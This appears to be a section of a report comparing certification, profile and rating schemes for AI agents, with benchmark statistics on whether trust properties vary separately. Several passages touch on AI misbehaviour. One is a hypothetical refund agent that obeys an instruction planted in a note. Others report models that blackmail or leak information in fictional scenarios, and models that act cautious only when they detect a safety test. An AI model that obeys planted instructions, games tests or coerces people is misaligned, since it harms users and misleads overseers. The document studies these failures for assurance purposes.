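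Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance gave mostly favourable opinions after a ten-minute presentation. Some expected assessors to disagree, and one thought mistakes could be "quite severe" for risky systems. Another could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment, because internal teams know the business better. Kim and colleagues concede that companies currently lack incentives to take part. They suggest assessing projects early to save money, and studying whether publishing the reports regularly would put pressure on companies.

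### AIUC-1: a certificate for agents

Insurance might provide the missing incentive. In 2025 a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by the software vendor Fin, the certificate covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Successful applicants get a certificate, not a rating for each area.

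Suppose the CV company turns its tool into an agent that also emails applicants and books interviews. Schellman, an auditing firm, advises companies with several agents to start with the riskiest, such as those that decide most independently or handle the most sensitive data. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's policies, safeguards and tests, and help it close them. According to Sensiba, another auditing firm, the auditor reports to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The audit combines a document review with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI, the British standards organisation, describes a narrower role for itself, auditing policies, processes and other operational controls.

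Schellman says most companies finish in four to eight weeks. Even a low-level Common Criteria evaluation took much longer, though it covered a different kind of product. The shorter process suits agents, which their makers update constantly, but it leaves less time to find unusual failures.

AIUC wrote the requirements for its own scheme, helps applicants meet them and decides who passes, so it has a commercial interest in seeing applicants succeed. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice AI company ElevenLabs obtained insurance cover together with its certificate. Such insurance could counter that interest, because an insurer that must pay when an agent causes damage has a strong reason to want honest tests. How strong that reason is for AIUC depends on how much of the loss it would bear itself, compared with what it earns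 from certificates and premiums.

Nobody has shown, for any of these schemes, that certified agents cause less damage than others. Insurance claims data could eventually show whether they do, but insurers often keep such data private, and any difference might arise because careful companies are more likely to apply for certification.

The ElevenLabs example also raises a question of scope. The company's platform runs more than three million agents for customer support, sales and other tasks, and customers can give them very different instructions and access to different data. A bank considering one of these agents would need to know which configuration the auditors tested, because an agent that can safely answer questions about opening hours may not be safe with account details.

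### When the model changes

Suppose the CV company replaces the language model in its tool with a newer one from the same supplier. The employer sees the same product name and marks, but some of the marks no longer describe the tool it is using.

| Scheme | Who pays | What the result covers | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE mark | The provider | One AI system and its intended use | New assessment if the change is a "substantial modification" |
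| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certified organisation | A management system | The certificate can stay valid if the organisation manages the change properly |
| AILuminate | MLCommons, with money from member companies | The version of the model that MLCommons tested | A new version needs a new test |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | Normally the seller | One product | The ratings need checking again |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Whoever commissions the assessment | One AI application | The operator should have planned how to detect and control changes |
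| Kim and colleagues' prototype | Not settled | One AI system throughout its life | Assessors return, ideally after each stage |
| AIUC-1 | The applicant | A defined product or agent | Technical tests at least every three months |

Under the AI Act, a change to a system that keeps learning after launch doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider described it in the documents for the first assessment. This lets the provider update the system without repeating the whole procedure each time. It also makes the first assessment harder, since the assessor has to judge a range of possible future systems as well as the current one.

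If the company launches its tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once the company significantly changes the tool's design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The company therefore has a reason to launch early and put off major improvements, even ones that would make the tool fairer. Common Criteria created a similar problem when buyers had to choose between an old certified version and a patched one without a certificate.

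Third-party certificates for high-risk systems such as face recognition can last up to four years, or five if the AI is part of a regulated product, although a notified body can suspend or withdraw them earlier. AIUC-1 certificates last only 12 months. Even with tests every three months, an agent could run on an untested model for almost that long if its maker switched models the day after a test. Printing the model version and the date of the last test on the certificate would let buyers notice the switch, and would work equally well with a mark, a grade or a profile.

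## Agent Reliability Profiles: four axes with a level attached

An AI agent's risk depends on both its model and what its owner lets it do. A bank could use the same model to summarise complaints for staff, who read every summary, and to issue refunds overnight, unsupervised. Any grade for the model would be the same for both uses. The bank could also change the risk in an afternoon by connecting the complaints agent to its payment system.

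Organisations that use agents are hard to place on a single scale too. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecoms, defence and banking. Two of the team had previously published a five-level maturity model, but they now think a single scale hides too much. The new model rates organisations on eight dimensions, and a higher rating isn't always better. A company wastes effort if it gives its agents little authority but checks everything they do, and it takes a serious risk if it gives them a lot of authority and few checks. The model is a hypothesis based on the interviews, and the team concedes that executives find a single scale easier to understand.

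### Agentic profiles and autonomy certificates

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. The other two are the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue and the range of tasks it can do.

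| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A higher number means more agency, not a better system. Three of the six pairs of systems can't be ranked. For example, the Waymo car acts more independently than Claude and affects the world more directly, but it can do fewer kinds of task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the same model's profile "may vary hugely" with its tools and environment.

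The efficacy rating itself comes from a collapse rule. An agent with complete control of a simulation and a robot that can take only a few minor actions in the physical world both get a 3, although only the robot could injure someone.

These profiles describe agents but do not certify them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a certificate that gives the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Its five levels are based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the lowest level the user directs the work, and at the highest the user can only watch or switch the agent off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels.

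To get a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working agent and evidence that it won't act more independently than the claimed level allows. The certificate would state a single level that applies only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a new tool could invalidate it.

Autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk, though. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, an agent runs in the background without supervision, but its only tool is a calculator. They also note that requiring a person's approval may barely reduce an agent's risk if the person just clicks a button. They leave open how to prevent such rubber-stamping.

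### One deployment and its limits

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed scheme in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026. Each agent that a financial institution uses would have a standard document. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and he and two co-authors are at MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate. US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk in April, and banks still have no shared way of describing what their agents may do.

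An Agent Reliability Profile covers a single deployment, *D*. This means a particular version of a model together with its surrounding software, tools, credentials, environment and accountable owner at a particular time. A bank that runs the same product in a test environment and in live operation needs two profiles. The scope of a profile is

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

and the issued profile is

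*P*(*D*) = {*S*(*D*), *E*, *F*, *V*, *I*}

The table explains the symbols, using an agent from the draft's appendix that helps a bank investigate possible money laundering. When the bank's monitoring software raises an alert about a customer's transactions, the agent examines the case and recommends what to do, and an analyst decides.

| Symbol | Meaning | Entry for the alert agent |
|---|---|---|
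| *T* | Autonomy tier | T2 |
| *O* | Operating domain | Retail alerts about two patterns: payments split up to avoid reporting rules, and money that moves on quickly |
| *A*⁺ | Permitted actions | Read, analyse, draft a report, recommend |
| *A*⁻ | Prohibited actions | Close a case, file with the authorities, freeze an account, contact anyone outside |
| *C* | Control envelope, the safeguards around the agent | Analyst approves every decision, read-only access to customer data, full record of the agent's work |
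| *E* | Evidence and where it came from | Test results, system settings, signed documents |
| *F* | Floors | No attempt at a prohibited filing, no invented facts in a report |
| *V* | Validity | One month, or until a material change |
| *I* | Issuer and other identifying details | Who issued and signed it, for which agent, by which method |

(The appendix doesn't fill in *E* and *I*, so those two entries are typical contents.)

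The four axes are the tier, the domain, the two lists of actions, and the controls. The tiers resemble the levels that carmakers use for automated driving.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it can't continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests only | Nobody needs to, since a person does the task | Drafts a summary for an analyst |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person | Drafts one client email |
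| T2 | Does a task of several steps, with approval for each material action | The person | Fills in a loan application, pausing before each write to the bank's systems |
| T3 | Does the whole task and asks for help when unsure | The person, after a handover | Closes low-scoring trading alerts |
| T4 | Acts without approval inside limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Blocks suspicious card payments in milliseconds |

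An agent whose limits nobody has specified gets a "U", for unprofiled.

The draft sorts actions into 12 classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo, from reading data, through moving money, to creating other agents. Considering actions alone, Hsu and colleagues judge a fully autonomous agent that can only read data to be less risky than an assistant that prepares a bank transfer for one-click approval. The control envelope comes from a catalogue of 55 safeguards. The profile records which ones the bank chose and whether they exist, but doesn't prescribe any.

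An assessor can test whether each part of the claim is true. For instance, the list of prohibited actions is false if the agent's credentials would let it close a case, even if it has never tried. Failing any one floor blocks the whole profile, however good the agent's average performance. The draft also keeps measures such as consistency and robustness separate, and takes many of them from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes 12 measures in place of a single success rate.

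Even so, the profile covers only whether an agent stays within its limits and works reliably inside them, not fairness, privacy compliance or cybersecurity. A loan agent could have an excellent profile and still treat some applicants unfairly.

### When approval becomes a habit

The alert agent is at T2 because an analyst approves every decision. Suppose the analysts get used to its recommendations and start approving them within seconds, without opening the case. The software still requires their approval, but Hsu and colleagues would now classify the agent as T3. A T2 rating requires logs showing that reviewers take time over proposals, edit some and reject others.

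The bank can't fix this by changing the label to T3. At that tier, assessors have to test whether the agent asks for help at the right moments and how long a person takes to regain control. The bank hasn't tested either, because it assumed a person was in control all along.

Habits like this are common among programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, most of them broad enough to cover practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

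A low rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, though. If a log shows that a reviewer rejected 3% of an agent's proposals, the reviewer may have done a perfect job, because those may have been the only wrong ones. But the log would look the same if 30% of the proposals were wrong and the reviewer missed at least nine in ten of them.

Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest inserting clearly wrong proposals, counting how many the reviewers catch, and blocking any they miss before they take effect. This measures attention much more directly. But nobody has yet worked out what share a reviewer must catch for T2, and staff would need protection from managers who might use the tests to punish them.

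A higher tier isn't necessarily more dangerous. The draft points out that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup has stopped paying attention. A regulator that banned T4 agents could push banks towards the less safe option.

### What voids a profile

The alert agent's profile expires after a month, but several kinds of change would normally void it sooner:

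- The bank gives it a new kind of alert, such as suspected terrorist financing.
- The bank lets it take more consequential actions, such as closing cases.
- Someone removes an important safeguard, such as the analyst's approval.
- The supplier or the bank changes the model or its surrounding software in a way that could alter tested behaviour.
- Another person becomes responsible for the agent.
- The agent gains new ways to delegate work to other agents.

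Software can read this list. In one of the draft's examples, a supplier releases a new model version for a bank's agent that handles payment problems. The change matches an entry on the list, so the bank suspends the profile until someone repeats the tests, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day. By comparison, an agent with an AIUC-1 certificate could run on an untested model for almost three months.

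The automatic check works only if the bank learns of the change. A void profile also doesn't switch the agent off. The bank has to decide again whether to use it, and a bank that depends on the agent may be reluctant to stop.

### Three levels of evidence and a headline

The profile describes the agent and grades the evidence for that description. At Level 1 ("asserted"), the bank compiles the profile from its documents and settings and runs no tests. At Level 2 ("validated"), the bank tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3 ("verified"), a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests there.

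Each axis can have a different level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four:

*L*(headline) = min(*L*_T, *L*_O, *L*_A, *L*_C)

The subscripts stand for the tier, the domain, the actions and the controls. Suppose the alert agent's tier rests on documents alone, the bank has tested how the agent handles its domain, and an outside firm has tested the agent's permitted actions and its controls. The levels are (1, 2, 3, 3) and the headline is Level 1, the same as for an agent that nobody has tested. Of the 81 possible combinations, 65 have a headline of Level 1.

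The lowest-rating rule is cautious, and it stops a bank from advertising the rating on its best-tested axis as if it applied to the whole agent. It also gives the bank a reason to work on the tier, where good evidence may be hardest to get. Even an independent assessor needs the bank's approval logs to judge whether people actually review what the agent does.

A separate flag shows whether an agent has also been tested on a benchmark in a shared test environment with hidden tasks that change over time. Only these results are comparable between institutions. The flag doesn't raise the level, because the shared environment differs from the one where the agent works. MLCommons (2025) has published a prototype maturity ladder for agent products. Under the draft, a product's position on such a ladder can be used as evidence in a profile but can't replace the profile.

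The scheme therefore combines an assurance profile for the agent's limits and results, floors that work like a conformity mark, and a level for the evidence.

Buyers may well quote only the headline level, as they did with EALs. Doing so would arguably be worse here, because "Level 3" could describe a tool that summarises phone calls or an agent that sends payments. The headline level rates the checking rather than the agent, as an AI Assurance Level does for a developer's audit.

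Some features of the draft make it less likely that the profile will be reduced to a single level. The profile belongs to one bank's deployment, so a supplier can't properly sell "a Level 3 agent", though suppliers have long sold "SIL 3" pumps despite a similar rule. Most readers will be risk specialists and supervisors. Others may be software, which doesn't need a short summary. For example, a payment system could look up an agent's profile to check whether the agent is cleared to make a request.

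Banks may prefer descriptions to grades. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*, two US banking associations asked NIST for a voluntary "nutrition label" covering an agent's purpose, data dependencies and safeguards. But a request from trade associations is weak evidence of what a purchasing department will read when it has 20 bids to compare. A simple precaution would be to print the tier and the most consequential permitted action next to the level, as in "Level 1, T2, may recommend but not decide".

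### R-BED: thirteen dimensions and no score

*R-BED* (Srivastava, November 2026) sets out 13 dimensions for a deployed AI system and gives no overall rating. Six concern technical failure, including data, accuracy and fairness. Four concern controls, such as human review and limits on how far a mistake can spread, and three concern consequences. The dimensions serve as headings for claims and evidence, without scores or weights. Each claim is marked as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable.

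Srivastava still requires the evidence to lead to one of five decisions: deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate or stop. Eight rules limit the choice. For example, nobody may fully deploy a system while a claim about a serious consequence is unresolved. R-BED has no rule for collapsing ratings into a single level, but its rules set minimum requirements for the decision.

In an invented example, a customer-service agent that can issue refunds reads a note containing a hidden instruction to issue one above its limit. The agent tries to do so in 3 of 20 tests. Its reply to the customer can still look normal, so a test that scored only replies might miss the problem.

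The team next tests whether other software stops the payment. In 25 forced attempts no refund goes through, but with so few attempts the true failure rate could be as high as 13.7%. That is above the 10% limit set in advance for a small pilot, so the claim stays unresolved. The team then adds an independent check on the server, and a separate reviewer makes 60 attempts. Again no refund goes through, which lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 6%, and the claim is now supported.

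The agent still can't go into full use, because nobody has evidence from realistic operation that unauthorised refunds never go through. The rules allow only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests. An average over all the tests could easily have hidden that gap.

R-BED also has separate scales for how well someone has shown that a control works (L0 to L3) and how independent the source of the evidence is (I0 to I3). Hsu and colleagues combine the two in their levels. The table applies both schemes to an approval step whose design has passed review.

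| What happened | Hsu and colleagues | R-BED |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested it | Level 1 | L1 |
| The team that built the agent tested it, and it worked | Level 2 | L2, I0 |
| The bank's independent validation department tested it, and it worked | Level 2 | L3, I2 |
| An outside firm tested it, and it worked | Level 3 | L3, I3 |
| An outside firm tested it, and it missed its target | No profile, if the target is a floor | L1, I3 |

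The second and third rows are the most useful comparison. Both get Level 2 in the draft, but a supervisor would probably trust a validation department with its own reporting line more than the agent's builders. In the last row, R-BED records a trustworthy test with a bad result, which a single scale for evidence can't show. But the two R-BED scales aren't completely separate, because a control can reach L3 only if the evidence comes from an independent source.

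Nobody has shown that either scheme improves decisions. Hsu and colleagues have not yet run their pilots. The first would check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. They also say that which parts of a profile best predict real incidents is an open question. Srivastava explicitly does not claim to improve decisions or outcomes, and proposes seven untested hypotheses.

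### Thousands of agents and constant changes

The work needed to profile agents depends on how many a bank has and how often they change. Hsu and colleagues cite a report from the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform. If each employee had one agent and every profile lasted a month, the bank would need 240,000 profiles a year. At an hour each, that would take more than 130 people working full-time.

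Testing takes more work. Srivastava calculates that it takes 299 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1%. To be that confident each month that fewer than 1% of the alert agent's reports contain invented facts, a bank would need almost 3,600 tests a year. Running them might take little effort, but if a person spent five minutes checking each report, that would add up to about 300 hours a year for a single agent. Few agents are worth that much work, so most would probably stay at Level 1.

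R-BED is designed to avoid unnecessary retesting. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on that component. In the refund example, a small correction to the agent's instructions affects none of the four pieces of evidence. A major model change invalidates one, requires a retest for another and a review for a third, and doesn't affect the fourth.

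This could save a lot of work, but only if the lists are accurate. A team under pressure has a reason to leave out a dependency, although R-BED treats the omission as a defect in the record. The method also doesn't yet account for many small changes that add up to a large one, which is how people usually edit an agent's instructions.

Hsu and colleagues propose a profile for the platform that a group of agents shares. It would guarantee, for example, that no agent on the platform can exceed a certain tier, use unregistered tools or access data it isn't authorized to see. An independent assessor could test these limits once at Level 3. The agents' own profiles would refer to the platform's and could stay at Level 1, and software could generate most of them from the platform's settings.

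This makes thousands of profiles affordable but the headline less informative. An agent inside independently tested limits would have the same Level 1 headline as one that nobody has tested. The platform's profile also covers only containment, so it doesn't show whether an agent does good work.

The arrangement also concentrates risk. If one agent breaks through a guaranteed limit, the platform's profile is void, and so is the profile of every agent that relies on it. Common Criteria had the same weakness when many certified products relied on one flawed Infineon library. Here, at least, each agent's profile would record its reliance on the platform, so the bank could quickly list the affected agents.

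Agents that work together cause a different problem, because a group can do things that none of its members can do alone. One agent might look up a customer's account, a second prepare a payment and a third submit it. Each could stay within its own profile while the group sent money to the wrong person. Hsu and colleagues therefore want a profile for the whole group that records how the agents communicate, who may delegate what and how credentials pass between them. They also want assessors to test the group as one system.

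That is feasible inside a single bank, though every new connection means more testing. It is harder when the third agent belongs to another company. The bank could record what that agent may do on its behalf, but would have to rely on the other company to report changes to the agent's model or tools.

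## Whether the trust properties of AI systems vary separately

A bank learns more from rating an agent on four axes than from a single level only if agents that do well on one axis often do badly on another. The same applies to the properties that people usually want from an AI model, such as reliability, security, honesty, fairness and resistance to misuse. The more these properties vary separately, the more information a single level loses.

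### How much one number can keep

Researchers can measure how separately trust properties vary by testing many models on several properties and calculating the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Its share of the total variance shows how much of that variation a single number could capture.

Suppose there are *k* properties, each rescaled to a variance of 1, and every pair has the same correlation *r*, which is zero or higher. The total variance is *k*. The best single number is the sum of the scores divided by √*k*, which has a variance of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. Its share of the total is therefore

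(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*

| Correlation between each pair of five properties | Share kept by one number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 84% |

Five unrelated properties already give 20%, so 36% is a weak result.

The first component's share of the variance can mislead when properties are negatively correlated. If two properties have a correlation of −0.8, the first component carries 90% of the variance, but it is the difference between the two scores. Their sum, which is closer to what a single level would report, carries only 10%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that principal component analysis treats all variance as shared, including measurement error. Factor analysis, a related method that some of the studies below use, estimates the error separately.

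### Capability has a strong common factor

One number keeps most of the information about capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The first principal component explained 71% of the variance in scores. The average correlation between the benchmarks was about 0.68, for which the formula gives a share of 70%.

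Later studies found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 models, compared with the 40–60% that researchers usually attribute to general intelligence in people.

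That 90% depends on the choice of the five benchmarks. The same study found a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on HumanEval, a test of writing code, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge that was not among the five. A company that wants a model to write software could learn very little from the model's MMLU-Pro score.

### Safety tests point in several directions

Ren and colleagues also checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with general capability. They worried about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a more capable model as a safer one. For each test in the table, a higher score means a safer model.

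| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing ethical norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Avoiding bias (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three methods) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

A single level that averaged these properties would combine some that improve as models get more capable with others that get worse. The 26 models are very old, but newer studies also find that safety has several dimensions.

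Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and analysed the 134 models with complete results. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly, while three factors, which the team calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, so knowing how readily a model refused dangerous requests was practically no help in predicting whether it told the truth. Refusal strictness and contextual harm were more closely related, with a correlation of 0.65.

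Two of the tests of whether models refuse harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but both had a correlation of about −0.7 with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that sound harmful. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on the first kind of test and 0% on the second, and a model that answers everything would do the reverse. Both would average 50%, so the average would not distinguish a useless model from a dangerous one.

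In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the results from 48. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked the models alike, even when they were meant to test different abilities. Safety benchmarks meant to test the same thing often ranked the models differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. The pattern held when the team analyzed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

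The results for agents are even more scattered. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models released in 2024 and 2025 on several agent-safety benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks. The table shows scores for four of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks. The best possible score is 1.

| Model | Recognising harmless behaviour (R-Judge) | Resisting planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Not completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
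|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored best of the 18 models on AgentHarm and worst on R-Judge. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so this small model may have scored well partly because it could not do the tasks.

The more knowledgeable of these agents weren't safer in every respect either. Models that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were also more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge scores and avoiding this behavior).

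None of these studies correlates all five properties listed at the start, and nobody can calculate a single reliable percentage for "trust" from them. But they make it hard to argue that measuring one of a model's trust properties is enough to know the others.

### Ability profiles based on what a task demands

A profile is more useful if it predicts how a system will do on untested tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, each running from 0 to 5 and above. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. The team estimates a system's ability on the same scales from how its success falls as the demands rise.

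In their illustration, a system has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and faces a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The profile predicts failure, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. Averages would suggest success, since the system's mean ability is 2.25 and the task's mean demand is 1.25.

The team tested 15 models and found that different design choices improved different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on the model's size, while logical reasoning and understanding other people improved in models trained to reason step by step. The profiles predicted success on individual questions better than machine-learning predictors that worked from the text of the question, especially for new kinds of task. Because the comparison was with those predictors, it doesn't show how much a profile adds to a single level.

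The scales also measure what a system can do, not whether it is honest or fair. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to propensities, a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways.

### Exceptions, and training for the grade

Suppose future models are much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.8 between accuracy and privacy. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 36 of every 1,000 models in the better half for accuracy would still be in the worst quarter for privacy, compared with about 200 at a correlation of 0.2. A hospital that buys one of the 36 does not benefit from the better privacy of the other 964.

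People pay a certifier largely to find those 36. An assessor who skipped the privacy test because accurate models usually protect privacy would miss all of them. Even a scheme that publishes only one level therefore needs to test each property separately, and should probably set a minimum for any property whose failure would be serious. If a failure would only be annoying, missing 36 in 1,000 may be acceptable.

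The correlation may also disappear once a grade depends on it. Researchers measure correlations in models whose developers mostly weren't trying to earn a grade. If a certifier tests only accuracy, developers may neglect privacy, as the restaurant staff graded on cleanliness neglected other precautions. The correlation between accuracy and privacy would then weaken.

How hard a grade is to exploit depends partly on how the scheme combines the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to include in training for its model to come first overall. It compares several rules for combining results, including the mean score and the mean win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen part. The table gives the median across models.

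| Benchmark | Under the mean score | Under the mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 subjects (28%) | 44.5 subjects (78%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 tasks (54%) | 22 tasks (92%) |

The calculation assumes that training on a subject raises the model to the top in that subject and changes nothing else. Under this assumption, a typical model could rank first on MMLU by mean score without improving in 41 of the 57 subjects. Real training probably affects the other subjects somewhat, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

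Separate results also help to expose models that behave unusually well only when they detect a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extremely cautious during a safety test, in some cases only on the type of harm they handled worst. The total score could still look normal, but the models passed hard questions while failing easier ones. A statistic based on that pattern, which can't be calculated from the total score alone, caught at least 80% of the cases of selective caution but also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

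### Why rankings from several tests are unstable

Changing the weights can reverse the order of real models as well as invented ones. In the agent table, GPT-4.1-nano has a mean of 0.72 and Claude-3-Haiku has 0.66. Counting AgentHarm double lowers GPT-4.1-nano to 0.64 and raises Claude-3-Haiku to 0.70.

A scheme could try to avoid weights by using only the order in which each test ranks the models, as if the tests were voters. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 limits what such a scheme can do. With three or more candidates, no rule can always turn the voters' rankings into one consistent ranking and also meet these conditions:

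- If every voter prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two, not on other candidates.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied the theorem to AI benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. Mean win rates violate the condition about other candidates. In an invented example, three tests rank model A above model B, and two rank B above A. Someone then adds model C, which loses to B on every test.

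| | Three tests | Two tests | A's wins | B's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before C enters | A, B | B, A | 3 | 2 |
| After C enters | A, B, C | B, C, A | 6 | 7 |

B overtakes A although the order of the two has not changed on any test. The win rate was the hardest rule to exploit by training, but a developer could instead try to exploit it by entering a weak model.

Such reversals happen with real models too. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked models on MMLU by accuracy, speed and brevity. On the world history questions, adding the inaccurate but fairly fast Llama-2 to the comparison moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

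Comparing models in pairs, and ranking higher the one that does better on most measures, solves that problem but can produce a cycle in which no model comes first. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

*Beyond Arrow* argues that Arrow's theorem often need not apply to benchmarks, because real measures don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Across about 199,000 cases, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. A single ranking is therefore easiest to defend when the measures nearly duplicate each other, which is also when a profile would add least. Where no consistent ranking exists, the paper suggests a shortlist in which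 each model beats every model outside it.

Zhang and Hardt found a similar trade-off between diversity and stability. They measured how much the tests in a benchmark disagree, and how far the overall ranking can move after changes that should be irrelevant. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some correct answers on a test with random ones. This keeps the models in the same order on that test but shrinks the gaps between them, so it works like giving the test less weight. For benchmarks based on win rates, they added weaker models. The correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96 or 0.77 for score averages and 0.61 or 0.50 for win rates, depending on how they measured instability.

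Certificates can still have levels. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, whereas a certifier can compare each system with fixed requirements. A product that meets the requirements for EAL4 keeps that level however many competitors enter the market. But the certifier has to decide what each level requires on every dimension, and that choice can favour some products as much as weighting the dimensions does.

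### Ratings that tests can't tell apart

Profiles have the opposite problem if they list properties that nobody can measure separately. A buyer who reads that a model is better at security than at privacy is relying on the difference between two ratings, and differences are less reliable than the ratings themselves. If both ratings have a reliability of *q* (the share of their variance that isn't measurement error) and a correlation of *r*, the reliability of the difference is

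(*q* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

If two ratings each have a reliability of *q* = 0.9 and correlate at *r* = 0.8, the gap between them has a reliability of 0.5, so half of the variation in the gap is noise even though each rating is highly reliable on its own. At *r* = 0.2, the reliability of the gap would be about 0.88. Gaps between separate ratings are therefore most trustworthy when the properties vary separately.

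Measurement error can also make related properties look separate. If two properties have a true correlation of 0.8 but each test has a reliability of only 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.4. Noisy tests may therefore explain some of the weak correlations between safety benchmarks. Another possible reason, according to Desai and colleagues, is that benchmarks with the same label may define a concept such as bias differently.

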